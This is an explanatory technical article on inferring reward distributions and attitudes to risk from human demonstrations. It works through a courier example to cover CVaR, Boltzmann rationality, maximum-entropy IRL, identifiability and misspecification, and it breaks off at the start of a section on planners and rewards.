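# Inferring Reward Distributions, Not Only Expected Reward, from Human Demonstrations Under Risk

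## Rewards, demonstrations and attitudes to risk

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring a reward function, a numerical account of what someone is pursuing, from a record of what that person does. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to Stuart Russell, who introduced it under this name in 1998, and to Kalman, who had studied essentially the same problem in 1964 as inverse optimal control. Engineers have since applied it to robots, self-driving cars and navigation in Google Maps, and most of them model the person as caring only about average results. That works tolerably for many everyday choices but badly when a choice carries a small chance of disaster, because a small certain loss and a tiny chance of a huge one can have the same average.

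A courier can reach a customer by a valley road or by a mountain road that is 10 minutes faster. In case A, the mountain road is rough, and every trip causes wear on the van equivalent to losing 12 minutes. In case B, the surface is fine, but each trip carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash equivalent to losing 12,000 minutes. If the valley road has a value of zero, the mountain road has a value of 10 − 12 = −2 in case A and an average value of 10 − 12,000/1,000 = −2 in case B. The courier takes the valley road in both cases, so an onlooker sees the same behavior.

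### The decision problem and the record of it

Researchers usually model such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). Its *states* are the situations the courier can be in (at the fork, at the customer's door or, in case B, in a ditch). Its *actions* are the two roads. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after each action. In case B, the mountain road leads to the ditch with probability 0.001 and to the customer with probability 0.999. The *reward* is a number for each step, here the minutes gained or lost compared with the valley road. "Markov" means the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action.

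There are two ways to model the crash. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) keeps every reward fixed and puts all the randomness in the transitions, so that a crash is a state with a large fixed penalty. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) allows the reward to be random, so that taking the mountain road from the fork brings +10 on most days and −11,990 on one day in a thousand. Both models give the same total rewards with the same probabilities, but the choice matters for inference because a method can recover a random reward only if its model allows rewards to be random.

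A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, such as "always take the valley road". The *return* is the sum of the rewards along one course of events,

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. A single trip has only one step, so its return is just its reward. The *expected return* is the average over everything that might happen, with each outcome weighted by its probability; for the mountain road in case B that is 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−11,990) = −2. Most IRL methods also use the *optimal Q-value*, Q\*(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. At the fork, Q\* is 0 for the valley road and −2 for the mountain road, in case A and case B alike.

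A *demonstration* is a record of states and the actions the demonstrator took in them. In an essay on how IRL can go wrong, Steinhardt and Evans describe the problem as an MDP with the reward missing. The learner is given the states, actions and transition probabilities, along with state-action pairs such as (fork, valley road), and has to infer the reward. This requires an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. Steinhardt and Evans stress that actions depend on beliefs as well as preferences, and that the learner observes neither. For example, a courier who avoids the mountain may dislike the wear, fear a crash or have a false belief about the road.

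### Risk-neutral and risk-averse choice

A *risk-neutral* courier ranks the roads by expected return alone. If the mountain road's wear in case A falls to 8 minutes and its crash penalty in case B falls to 8,000 minutes, the road is worth +2 minutes a trip on average in both cases, and a risk-neutral courier takes it in both. A *risk-averse* courier may take it in case A but refuse it in case B, giving up an average of 2 minutes a trip to avoid the risk of a crash.

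One way to express this is a *utility function* U, a curve that converts each possible return into a score before the averaging. The courier then picks the policy with the highest

$$\mathbb{E}[U(G)].$$

A straight line gives risk neutrality. A concave curve, which flattens as returns rise, gives risk aversion, and a convex curve, which steepens, gives risk seeking. If the courier counts each minute lost as two and each minute gained as one, U is concave. At the lower prices, the mountain road then scores +2 in case A and about −6 in case B, so the courier takes the mountain road in case A and the valley road in case B. At the original prices, the mountain road scores −4 and about −14, so the courier takes the valley road in both cases. If each minute gained counts as two and each minute lost as one, the courier is risk-seeking. The mountain road then scores about +8 in case B at the original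 prices, and the courier takes it.

Case A alone cannot reveal a demonstrator's attitude to risk. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in a deterministic environment, every strictly increasing utility function has the same optimal policies as risk neutrality. They also point out that caution can vary with how much a person already has. They expect most people with no money to prefer a sure 50 euros to a gamble on 150 euros or nothing, but to find the gamble more sensible if they already have 1,000 euros. A risk-sensitive policy may therefore have to depend on both the reward accumulated so far and the current state.

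The other common tool is a *risk measure*, a rule ρ that turns a whole distribution of costs Z into one number,

$$Z \mapsto \rho(Z),$$

by which the courier ranks the roads. The plain average is itself a risk measure, the risk-neutral one. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, prefer risk measures to utility functions as models of people. Their reasons are that experiments keep turning up risky choices that expected utility describes badly, and that expected utility makes no distinction between known and unknown odds, which people often do.

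The risk measure that matters most here is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost within the worst fraction α of cases. *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a formula, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, that also works when there are only a few possible outcomes. With α as the size of the tail, it reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(Z-\eta,\,0)]\right\}.$$

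The minimising η is the cut-off at which the worst fraction begins, and the second term adds the costs beyond it. If α is 5% and the courier's 1,000 trips over the mountain in case B include exactly one crash, the worst 50 trips are the crash, at a cost of 11,990, and 49 ordinary trips that each save 10 minutes. The average cost of these 50 trips is 230, compared with 2 in case A. When α is 100%, CVaR is the plain average, which is again 2 in both cases.

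A common shorter definition takes the average of all costs at or above the cut-off. This is correct for continuous costs but fails for a rare crash. In case B, the cut-off for the worst 5% is the cost of an ordinary, crash-free trip. Every trip has at least that cost, so the shorter definition averages over all trips and gives 2, the overall mean. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives a correction, which is to count all outcomes above the cut-off and only enough of the probability at the cut-off to make up the rest of the worst fraction.

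*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) computes policies using a second interpretation of CVaR. CVaR equals the average after an imaginary adversary has shifted the odds as unfavourably as possible, without multiplying the probability of any outcome by more than 1/α. At 5% the limit is a factor of 20, so the probability of the crash rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, and the average cost is again 230. When choosing between these two roads, a courier who looks at the worst 5% of outcomes therefore makes the same choice as a risk-neutral courier who believes the crash is 20 times more likely than it is.

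### Choices with mistakes in them

People also take the worse road now and then for no good reason. The usual way to allow for this is *Boltzmann rationality*, which *Human irrationality* (2021) describes as the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. It makes better actions exponentially more probable:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}.$$

The parameter beta (β) sets how reliably the courier chooses the better road. At β = 0 the courier picks at random, and as β grows without limit the probability of choosing the better road approaches 1. With 2 minutes between the roads, the courier chooses the valley with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2β)), which is 55% at β = 0.1 and 88% at β = 1. These percentages are the same in case A and case B because the rule depends only on Q\*, which is an average. A low β makes the courier careless rather than risk-seeking,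 since the courier takes a worse road with a certain loss as often as one with a possible crash and the same average.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reviews the arguments for the rule. One is that it is the maximum-entropy distribution (roughly, the one that assumes the least) that fits certain constraints from observed behaviour. Another derives it from a model of agents who must spend energy to find out which option is best. The paper also objects that noise cannot explain all the ways people fail to choose optimally. In the courier example, someone who badly overrates a 1 in 1,000 chance makes the same error every morning, whereas Boltzmann errors vary randomly from one morning to the next.

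Learners also tend to use one fixed beta for all their data. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which is about inferring rewards from people's comparisons of model outputs, proposes a lower beta wherever a cognitive bias is likely to have distorted the judgement. This gives the suspect data less weight but doesn't identify the direction of the bias.

### Four meanings of "a distribution over rewards"

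Researchers use this phrase, or something close to it, for four different things.

A *reward distribution* describes a reward that is itself random. In case B, the mountain road gives +10 with probability 0.999 and −11,990 with probability 0.001; in case A, it gives −2 for certain. Wu and colleagues give examples other than driving. A robot handling something fragile can get different results from identical movements, and the dopamine signals that help to shape an animal's behaviour vary from trial to trial. Someone who mistakes this randomness for uncertainty about a fixed reward will expect more data to remove it, and will plan as if the road added 2 minutes to every trip.

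A *return distribution* is the distribution of total reward that a policy can produce. Suppose the courier drives the mountain road 1,000 times and goes back to work after any crash. In case A the total is always −2,000. In case B there is a 37% chance of no crash and a total of +10,000, a 37% chance of one crash and a total of −2,000, and a 26% chance of at least two crashes and a total of −14,000 or worse. Inferring the reward distribution directly from such totals leads to error, because fixed rewards combined with random transitions, or a policy that switches between roads, can produce the same return distribution.

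The terminology is confusing because similar names are used for different things. Researchers first called the return distribution a "value distribution", according to *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023). *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses nearly the same term for uncertainty about the *average* return, which comes from limited knowledge of the environment. Uncertainty is called *aleatoric* when it comes from chance in the world and *epistemic* when it comes from lack of knowledge.

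The *posterior over reward functions* is epistemic, and the uncertainty is the learner's. The learner starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function r, multiplies it by the probability of the demonstrations D under that candidate, and rescales:

$$p(r \mid D) \propto p(D \mid r)\,p(r).$$

Bajgar and colleagues use the Boltzmann rule for p(D | r). A learner might assign probability one half to each of two hypotheses, that a crash costs the courier 12,000 and that it costs 24,000. The crash is equally rare under both. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a small example of an agent confusing such a posterior with a return distribution. One option gives a reward of 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin, another gives, say, 0.9 for certain, and the agent knows this. The agent uses Thompson sampling, so it draws one guess from its posterior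 and acts on it. Since it has nothing left to learn, it should take the 0.9 every time. If it mistakenly draws from the coin's return distribution instead, it picks the coin in half of the rounds and loses 0.2 a round on average, however long it plays. The opposite mistake is to treat uncertainty about the average return as the spread of outcomes, which misleads a risk-averse agent about how much it could lose.

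*Value uncertainty* is the demonstrator's uncertainty about their own values. A new courier may know the odds of a crash and still not know how much a crash, or ten minutes saved, matters to them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers, while a recommendation system tries to infer the viewer's taste. In one of the paper's models, the viewer follows the Boltzmann rule using a current *estimate* of the reward instead of the true reward, and the estimate approaches the truth with experience. The essay *Value uncertainty* uses the term more widely, to include an observer's doubts about someone else's values. It separates both kinds of uncertainty from value conflict, in which a person is sure of two values that pull in opposite directions. A learner that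 ignores the demonstrator's value uncertainty will mistake an experiment for a settled preference, for example by treating a new courier's first week of trial runs over the mountain as evidence that crashes hardly matter to them.

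## Why standard inverse reinforcement learning recovers only expected reward

Most standard IRL methods compare policies by their expected return, and each of the courier's two roads has the same expected return in case A as in case B. The methods differ in what they take as input and in how they pick one reward from the many that fit.

### Optimality as a list of inequalities

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) begins with the easiest case. The learner knows the demonstrator's entire policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and assumes the policy is optimal. It must infer a reward R(s) for each state.

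Let a₁ be the action the demonstrator takes in each state, P_{a₁} the matrix of transition probabilities under that action, and P_a the matrix under some other action a. The values of the states then satisfy V = R + γP_{a₁}V, which gives V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better states on average, so P_{a₁}V ≥ P_aV. Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* set out this argument from the Bellman equations. Substituting for V gives

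$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

Suppose a trip can end in three ways, with reward v for arriving by the valley, m for arriving over the mountain and d for landing in the ditch. The valley road is optimal if v ≥ 0.999m + 0.001d, which is one inequality in three unknowns. The rewards in case B satisfy it (v = 0, m = 10, d = −11,990), and so do v = 0 and m = d = −2. Setting all three to zero also works, because the courier is then indifferent between the roads.

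Ng and Russell therefore add a preference among the rewards that fit, and choose one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from its rivals. Cevher, in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, writes this as maximising the gap between the demonstrated action and the second-best one, summed over states, with a penalty λ on the total size of the rewards. Slides from Brown University (2024) add a limit R_max, since otherwise the gap could grow for ever. The courier's learner then maximises

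$$v - 0.999\,m - 0.001\,d - \lambda\,(|v| + |m| + |d|).$$

For any λ between 0.001 and 0.999, the solution is v = R_max, m = −R_max and d = 0. The ditch gets zero reward because each unit placed there widens the gap by only a thousandth of a unit, which is less than the penalty it incurs. Under the preference for simple rewards, the courier's refusal is therefore explained by a dislike of arriving over the mountain and not by the crash, though nothing in the demonstrations favours that explanation.

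### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aim to perform as well as the demonstrator without necessarily finding the true reward. They describe each state by a list of features φ(s), such as whether the car has just collided with another or is in the middle lane, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum w · φ(s) with unknown weights w. The expected return of a policy π is then

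$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t)\Big] = w\cdot\mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's *feature expectations*. If the features are minutes saved and crashes, the mountain road in case B has μ = (10, 0.001). With weights of 1 and −12,000, its value is −2.

The learner estimates the demonstrator's feature expectations by averaging over the trajectories. It starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weight vector of length at most 1 under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats until the margin is at most some small ε. The learner can then mix the policies on the list to come within ε of the demonstrator's feature expectations. Since expected return is w · μ, the mixture's expected return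 is also within ε of the demonstrator's for any true weight vector of length at most 1. Abbeel and Ng state that the weights found along the way may be wrong.

Their guarantee covers only the average. The learner carries out a mixture by drawing one policy at the start and following it to the end. Suppose a demonstrator makes 1,000 mountain trips, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash, and the mixture is equally likely to draw a policy that never crashes or one with a 2 in 1,000 chance of a crash on each trip. Both lead to one crash on average, but the chance of three or more crashes is 8% for the demonstrator and 16% for the mixture, a difference that feature matching does not account for.

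### Maximum entropy

Many distributions over paths have the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one with the highest entropy, which expresses no preference between paths beyond what the match requires. In a world without chance, the probability of a path ζ with total features f_ζ is

$$P(\zeta) \propto e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta},$$

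where θ is the vector of reward weights. The inputs are the same as for Abbeel and Ng. The learner adjusts θ to make the recorded paths as probable as possible, and the direction of each adjustment is the demonstrated feature counts minus the counts the model currently predicts. It stops when the two agree. What comes out is a set of weights and a policy that chooses at random among actions, with better ones more likely.

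Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On 53.0% of 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route matched at least 90% of the driver's route. The figure was 50.4% for a model that applied the Boltzmann rule action by action and 43.1% for a model that predicted the fastest route. But they treated the road network as deterministic, so the experiment barely tests how the method handles chance.

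Later work often writes maximum-entropy IRL as a contest between a policy and a reward. Wu and colleagues use the form

$$\max_\pi \min_r\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r(s,a)] + \mathcal{H}(\pi) + \psi(r).$$

Here π_E is the demonstrator's policy, and both averages run over the state-action pairs each policy visits, with later visits discounted. The demonstrations enter the objective only through the average of r under π_E. H(π) is the entropy of the learner's action choices, and ψ is an optional penalty on the reward, set to zero in the plain version. The inner step finds the reward that maximizes the demonstrator's advantage over the learner in average reward. The outer step then improves the learner's policy under that reward while keeping it as random as possible. With no penalty and no restriction on r, if the two policies visited some pair with different frequencies,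 a large enough positive or negative reward on that pair could make the advantage arbitrarily large. The optimal learner must therefore match the demonstrator's visit frequencies, and the first two terms cancel.

### Why only the mean reward counts

Now suppose the reward R_t at each step is random, with a mean r̄(s, a) that depends on the state and action. The expected return of any policy is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[R_t] = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\big[\bar r(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

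The first equality holds because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The second averages over the reward draw first and over states and actions afterwards. The right-hand side contains only mean rewards, so replacing each random reward with its mean changes no policy's expected return. The optimal policies, the Q-values and the Boltzmann probabilities of every possible demonstration also stay the same. No amount of data from a risk-neutral demonstrator can therefore distinguish a random reward from its mean.

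This result holds only if the demonstrator learns nothing from a reward draw about later states or rewards beyond what the observed states already reveal. Suppose the mountain road brings +20 or −24 with equal probability, an average of −2. If the reward is drawn independently each morning, a risk-neutral courier never takes the road. If the builders fixed the reward when they laid the surface, the courier should try the road once and keep using it if it turns out well. Over ten trips this gains −2 + ½ × 9 × 20 = 88 minutes on average. A fixed reward of −2 can't explain the trial trip. For the result to hold again, the learner has to include in the state what the courier knows about the surface.

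In the original example the condition holds, so Ng and Russell's inequalities, feature matching and the max-min form of maximum entropy all compare 0 with −2 in both case A and case B. Wu and colleagues note more generally that reward distributions with the same mean can differ in variance, skewness or tails without affecting the usual objectives. Bayesian IRL, which assigns probabilities to candidate reward functions, also cannot distinguish such distributions when it uses the Boltzmann rule.

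Real couriers may not be risk-neutral, in which case the standard methods also misestimate the mean. At the lower prices from the previous section, the mountain road gains an average of 2 minutes a trip in both cases, but a risk-averse courier refuses it in case B. A learner that assumes risk neutrality will infer from this refusal that the road's average reward is zero or less.

### A model that is optimistic about chance

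One well-known method does distinguish case A from case B, but for a bad reason. When actions have random results, the exact maximum-entropy calculation becomes intractable, so Ziebart and colleagues (2008) use an approximation that assumes randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. Their algorithm weights each action by the average of the *exponentiated* values of the states it may lead to. In logarithms, and without discounting, the value of an action becomes

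$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(s')}\big].$$

With beta at 1, the mountain road in case B gets a value of

$$\log\left(0.999\,e^{10} + 0.001\,e^{-11{,}990}\right) \approx 9.999.$$

The second term is practically zero, and making the crash worse only brings it closer to zero. The road's value therefore never falls below 9.999, and the model puts the chance of the courier choosing the valley below 1 in 20,000, however bad the crash is. If a learner with this model observes the courier avoiding the mountain on most days, it can explain this only by lowering its estimate of the reward for a crash-free trip, so it mistakes case B for case A.

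The problem arises because the model scores complete paths after their random outcomes are settled. A path that ends in the ditch scores so low that it adds almost nothing to the total, as if the courier could choose the outcome. The exponential is a convex utility function, so risk seeking is built into the model. A much lower beta would weaken the effect, but the road's value can fall below zero only if beta is under about 0.0001. At that level, a courier would choose almost at random between two safe roads 10 minutes apart.

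Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, and Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, developed a version for settings where information arrives step by step. Each choice may depend only on what has happened so far. The courier therefore chooses a road before learning whether there will be a crash, and the calculation has to respect that order:

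$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

The model now applies exponentials only to the courier's own choices and takes a plain average over chance outcomes. The mountain road in case B is worth −2 again. The table compares the two models at beta 1, with the valley road worth zero.

| Cost of a crash, in minutes | Mountain road's value, 2008 model | Chance of taking it | Mountain road's value, causal entropy | Chance of taking it |
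|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | over 99.99% | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 12,000 | 9.999 | over 99.99% | −2 | 12% |
| 24,000 | 9.999 | over 99.99% | −14 | about 1 in 1.2 million |

The causal version also keeps an advantage that Ziebart and colleagues claimed for scoring whole paths. In their example, three equally good routes lead to the same place, and two of them share a first leg. The Boltzmann rule applied to ordinary Q-values gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. The 2008 model gives each route a probability of one third. The causal version does too, because V includes both routes beyond the shared leg.

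*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called the causal version the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. The causal version removes the false optimism by making the model risk-neutral about chance, so it again treats case A and case B the same.

### Rescaling, shaping and missing comparisons

Demonstrations don't fully determine even the mean reward. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged. A Boltzmann demonstrator with a gap of 2 minutes and a beta of 1 behaves exactly like one with a gap of 20 minutes and a beta of 0.1, so a learner that fixes beta in advance also fixes the scale of the rewards by assumption.

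*Potential-based shaping* is less obvious. It assigns a number Ψ(s), called a potential, to each state and changes the reward of a step from s to s′ into

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s') - \Psi(s).$$

Suppose the mountain road in case A has two legs, from the fork to a pass and from the pass to the customer, each with a reward of −1. With γ = 1 and a potential of 50 at the pass and 0 everywhere else, the rewards of the two legs become −1 + 50 = 49 and −1 − 50 = −51. The total is still −2, so the courier behaves as before, but the new rewards would mean that the courier loves reaching the pass and hates leaving it. The added terms cancel in the same way along any longer path.

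For the causal-entropy model, shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity that is left once beta is fixed. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the rewards compatible with a policy π are exactly those of the form

$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a \mid s) + f(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')],$$

where f can be any function of the state (subject to a technical condition). The learner is free to choose one number per state.

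This freedom can turn case A into case B. Suppose the ditch is a state in which the courier can only wait for a tow truck, and the courier takes the valley road 88% of the time with beta at 1. If f is zero at the ditch, and the learner sets f at the fork so that the valley road has a reward of 0, the formula gives −2 for the mountain road and 0 for the ditch. If f is −12,000 at the ditch instead, the mountain road has a reward of 10 and the ditch −12,000. Both rewards always predict the same choices.

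The last two examples differ in a way that matters for risk. In the first, shaping leaves the total reward of each trip unchanged. The second averages the potential over the possible next states, which preserves only the average total. A risk-averse courier would behave the same after the first change but might not after the second.

The demonstrations don't determine the ditch's reward because the courier has no choice to make there. Rewards are also uncertain in places the demonstrations don't reach. If the courier could deliver to the harbour but never does, we can infer only an upper limit on the harbour's reward, assuming the courier acts optimally. If the courier has no way to get there, any value for the harbour's reward is consistent with the demonstrations.

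### Narrowing the feasible set

Recent theoretical work often studies the whole *feasible set*, which contains every reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal, or fits whatever other model of behaviour the learner assumes. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterises this ambiguity under the most common models of behaviour and argues that its importance depends on what the learned reward is used for. A learner may imitate the courier well with the wrong reward, but it needs the right one to understand what the courier wants.

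A second environment can help if it changes the odds of the outcomes that the learner can't separate. Let x be the reward of the mountain road and y the reward of the ditch, with the valley road fixed at 0. The first set of observations, at beta 1, shows only that x + 0.001y = −2. If the council then puts up barriers that make crashes impossible, the learner can infer x directly from the courier's choices. If x = 10, the first equation gives y = −12,000. Resurfacing the valley road would not have helped, because the mountain road would still combine x and y in the same proportions. The method also requires the learner to treat the crash as a state. If the learner's model instead hides the crash inside a random reward, the barriers change that reward, so the two sets of observations are about different unknowns.

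Additional demonstrators can also narrow the set, even if none of them is very good. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give each demonstrator a declared limit on how far their expected return falls short of the best possible. The learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy every limit. Suppose one courier's choice of the valley is optimal, while another always takes the mountain road and loses at most 3 minutes a trip on average. Together they place the mountain road's mean reward between −3 and 0. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if they spend enough of their time, relative to their declared shortfall, on state-action pairs nobody has tried before. With sufficient coverage, the learner can recover the rewards that fit an optimal demonstrator without seeing a near-optimal one.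 However, the limits all concern expected returns, so the couriers' limits give the same interval in case A and case B.

Other methods narrow the set by assumption. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that may change over time. This makes the ambiguity worse, because the reward has a free parameter for every state at every time step. They look for the reward that changes as rarely as possible, working backwards from the end and extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain the policy. They also look for rewards that use as few features as possible. Belomestny and colleagues use a least-squares rule to pick one standard reward from the compatible set, which they describe as a choice of representative. These rules return an answer even if the courier's real reward isn't simple or isn't the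 standard one.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing whatever has the smallest worst-case loss over that set. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities to the two rewards above, with the mountain road at −2 and the ditch at 0, or the road at 10 and the ditch at −12,000, and must choose a route after the barriers go up. Always taking the valley could lose 10 minutes a trip, and always taking the mountain could lose 2. The robust policy takes the mountain five times in six, which limits the expected loss to about 1.7 minutes under either reward. Lazzati and Metelli call this remaining worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for the task. If the crash risk had doubled instead,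 the valley would have been better under both rewards, and the same demonstrations would have been enough to choose without any loss.

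## Why the same actions fit different beliefs and values

The learner could infer a crash penalty of 12,000 minutes from the barriers on the mountain road only because it knew how likely the courier thought a crash was. Without that knowledge, the courier's choices before and after the barriers were added show only that a crash-free trip is worth 10 minutes and that the risk of a crash subtracts 12 minutes. Those 12 minutes are the believed probability of a crash multiplied by its penalty, and many combinations of probability and penalty give the same product.

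| Chance of a crash, as the courier sees it | Cost of a crash, in minutes | Mountain road's value to the courier | Its value at the true odds of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 120 | −2 | 9.88 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12,000 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,200,000 | −2 | −1,190 |

With beta at 1, all three couriers take the mountain road 12% of the time. A learner who assumes the couriers know the true odds infers a penalty of 12,000 for each. But the courier who expects a scrape every tenth trip would gain nearly 10 minutes a trip from hearing the true odds. The courier who dreads a disaster but thinks it nearly impossible underestimates the danger a hundredfold and should never take the road.

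Someone who buys health insurance may think they are likely to fall ill, or may think illness is unlikely but expect to need money more if it happens. If the value of an outcome can depend in any way on the state of the world, we can't infer from choices alone how likely a person thinks each state is.

### Assuming beliefs, or asking about them

Economists faced this problem when inferring preferences from data on careers, schooling and purchases. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the task as recovering a discount factor, a reward function and beliefs about transitions from a policy. By their count, a problem with ten states and two actions has 211 unknown numbers, and the policy provides only 10 known ones. Researchers usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, which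 can be estimated separately. Researchers can also assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that takes the reward as known (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it) and infers what servers believe about where to aim. Even with the reward known, inferring those beliefs requires some restrictions on their form.

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that rational expectations are often "implausible in the extreme" because people, like economists, have to learn from limited data. This objection is particularly strong for rare events. A courier has a 37% chance of driving the mountain road 1,000 times without a crash if the risk is 1 in 1,000 per trip, and a 90% chance if it is 1 in 10,000. The courier can hardly tell the two risks apart from experience, yet the inferred penalty for a crash differs tenfold between them.

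Manski uses the ultimatum game to show how a wrong assumption about beliefs can lead to a wrong conclusion about values. A proposer offers to split a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have interpreted as a preference for fairness. Manski compares six kinds of proposer, combining two sets of values with three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. Selfish proposers care only about their own payoff, and fair-minded ones care about the product of the two payoffs. With $12 to divide, the selfish proposers offer $3, $6 or $6, depending on their beliefs, and the fair-minded ones offer $6, $6 or $8. For example, a selfish proposer who thinks the chance of acceptance is c/12 for an offer of c dollars has an expected payoff of (12 − c) × c/12, which is highest at c = 6. Four of the six kinds offer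 exactly half, so an even split doesn't show whether a proposer is selfish or fair-minded.

Manski's remedy is to ask people for their probabilities and combine the answers with the data on their choices. If a courier honestly answers "about 1 in 1,000", that identifies the middle row of the courier table. Some people may have no precise figure in mind, so he suggests letting them give a range. If the courier's range is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the courier could consider a crash as bad as losing anywhere from 12,000 to 120,000 minutes.

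### When the learner has the wrong model of the person

A model is *misspecified* if the truth isn't among the possibilities it allows. Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways a misspecified model can lead a learner to misread a person. The learner may be wrong about which actions are available. If the courier's van is too wide for the mountain road and the learner doesn't know it, the learner will infer a strong dislike of mountains. The learner may also be wrong about what the person knows. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, a learner that assumes they knew will conclude that they wanted a walk. Or the learner may miss a long-term plan. If a person does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A model with the right goal but a few small errors about the plan may predict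 fewer of them.

Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task, cares about finishing it, and puts it off until the last day. One learner assumes that the person is optimal apart from random noise. The other also allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which rewards lose much of their value over a short first delay and less over later ones, so starting tomorrow keeps looking better than starting today. After six days, the first learner assigns a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person finishes on the last day, this learner attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it started. The second learner never assigns a high probability to the wrong answer.

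Skalse treats misspecification and partial identifiability as separate problems, and the simulation shows why. With a correct model, the data may leave several rewards possible, but the true one is among them. With a misspecified model, more data can make the learner more confident in a false reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can make the inference far from correct. Shaping helps explain this, because potentials cancel only under the right discount factor. If the learner's discount factor is off by 0.001, a potential of 100,000 minutes leaves a residue of 100 minutes, and the demonstrations don't limit how large the potential can be.

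*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers improving the model of the demonstrator by adding detail by hand or by learning the model from data. A case from Steinhardt and Evans suggests a limit on learning it from data. A long-term smoker would go on smoking in almost any circumstances, even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking therefore predicts his behaviour very well, and so does the theory that he is addicted and doesn't value it. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that even unlimited data from random hypothetical situations wouldn't lead standard IRL to his true values.

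### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this suspicion into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is whatever turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

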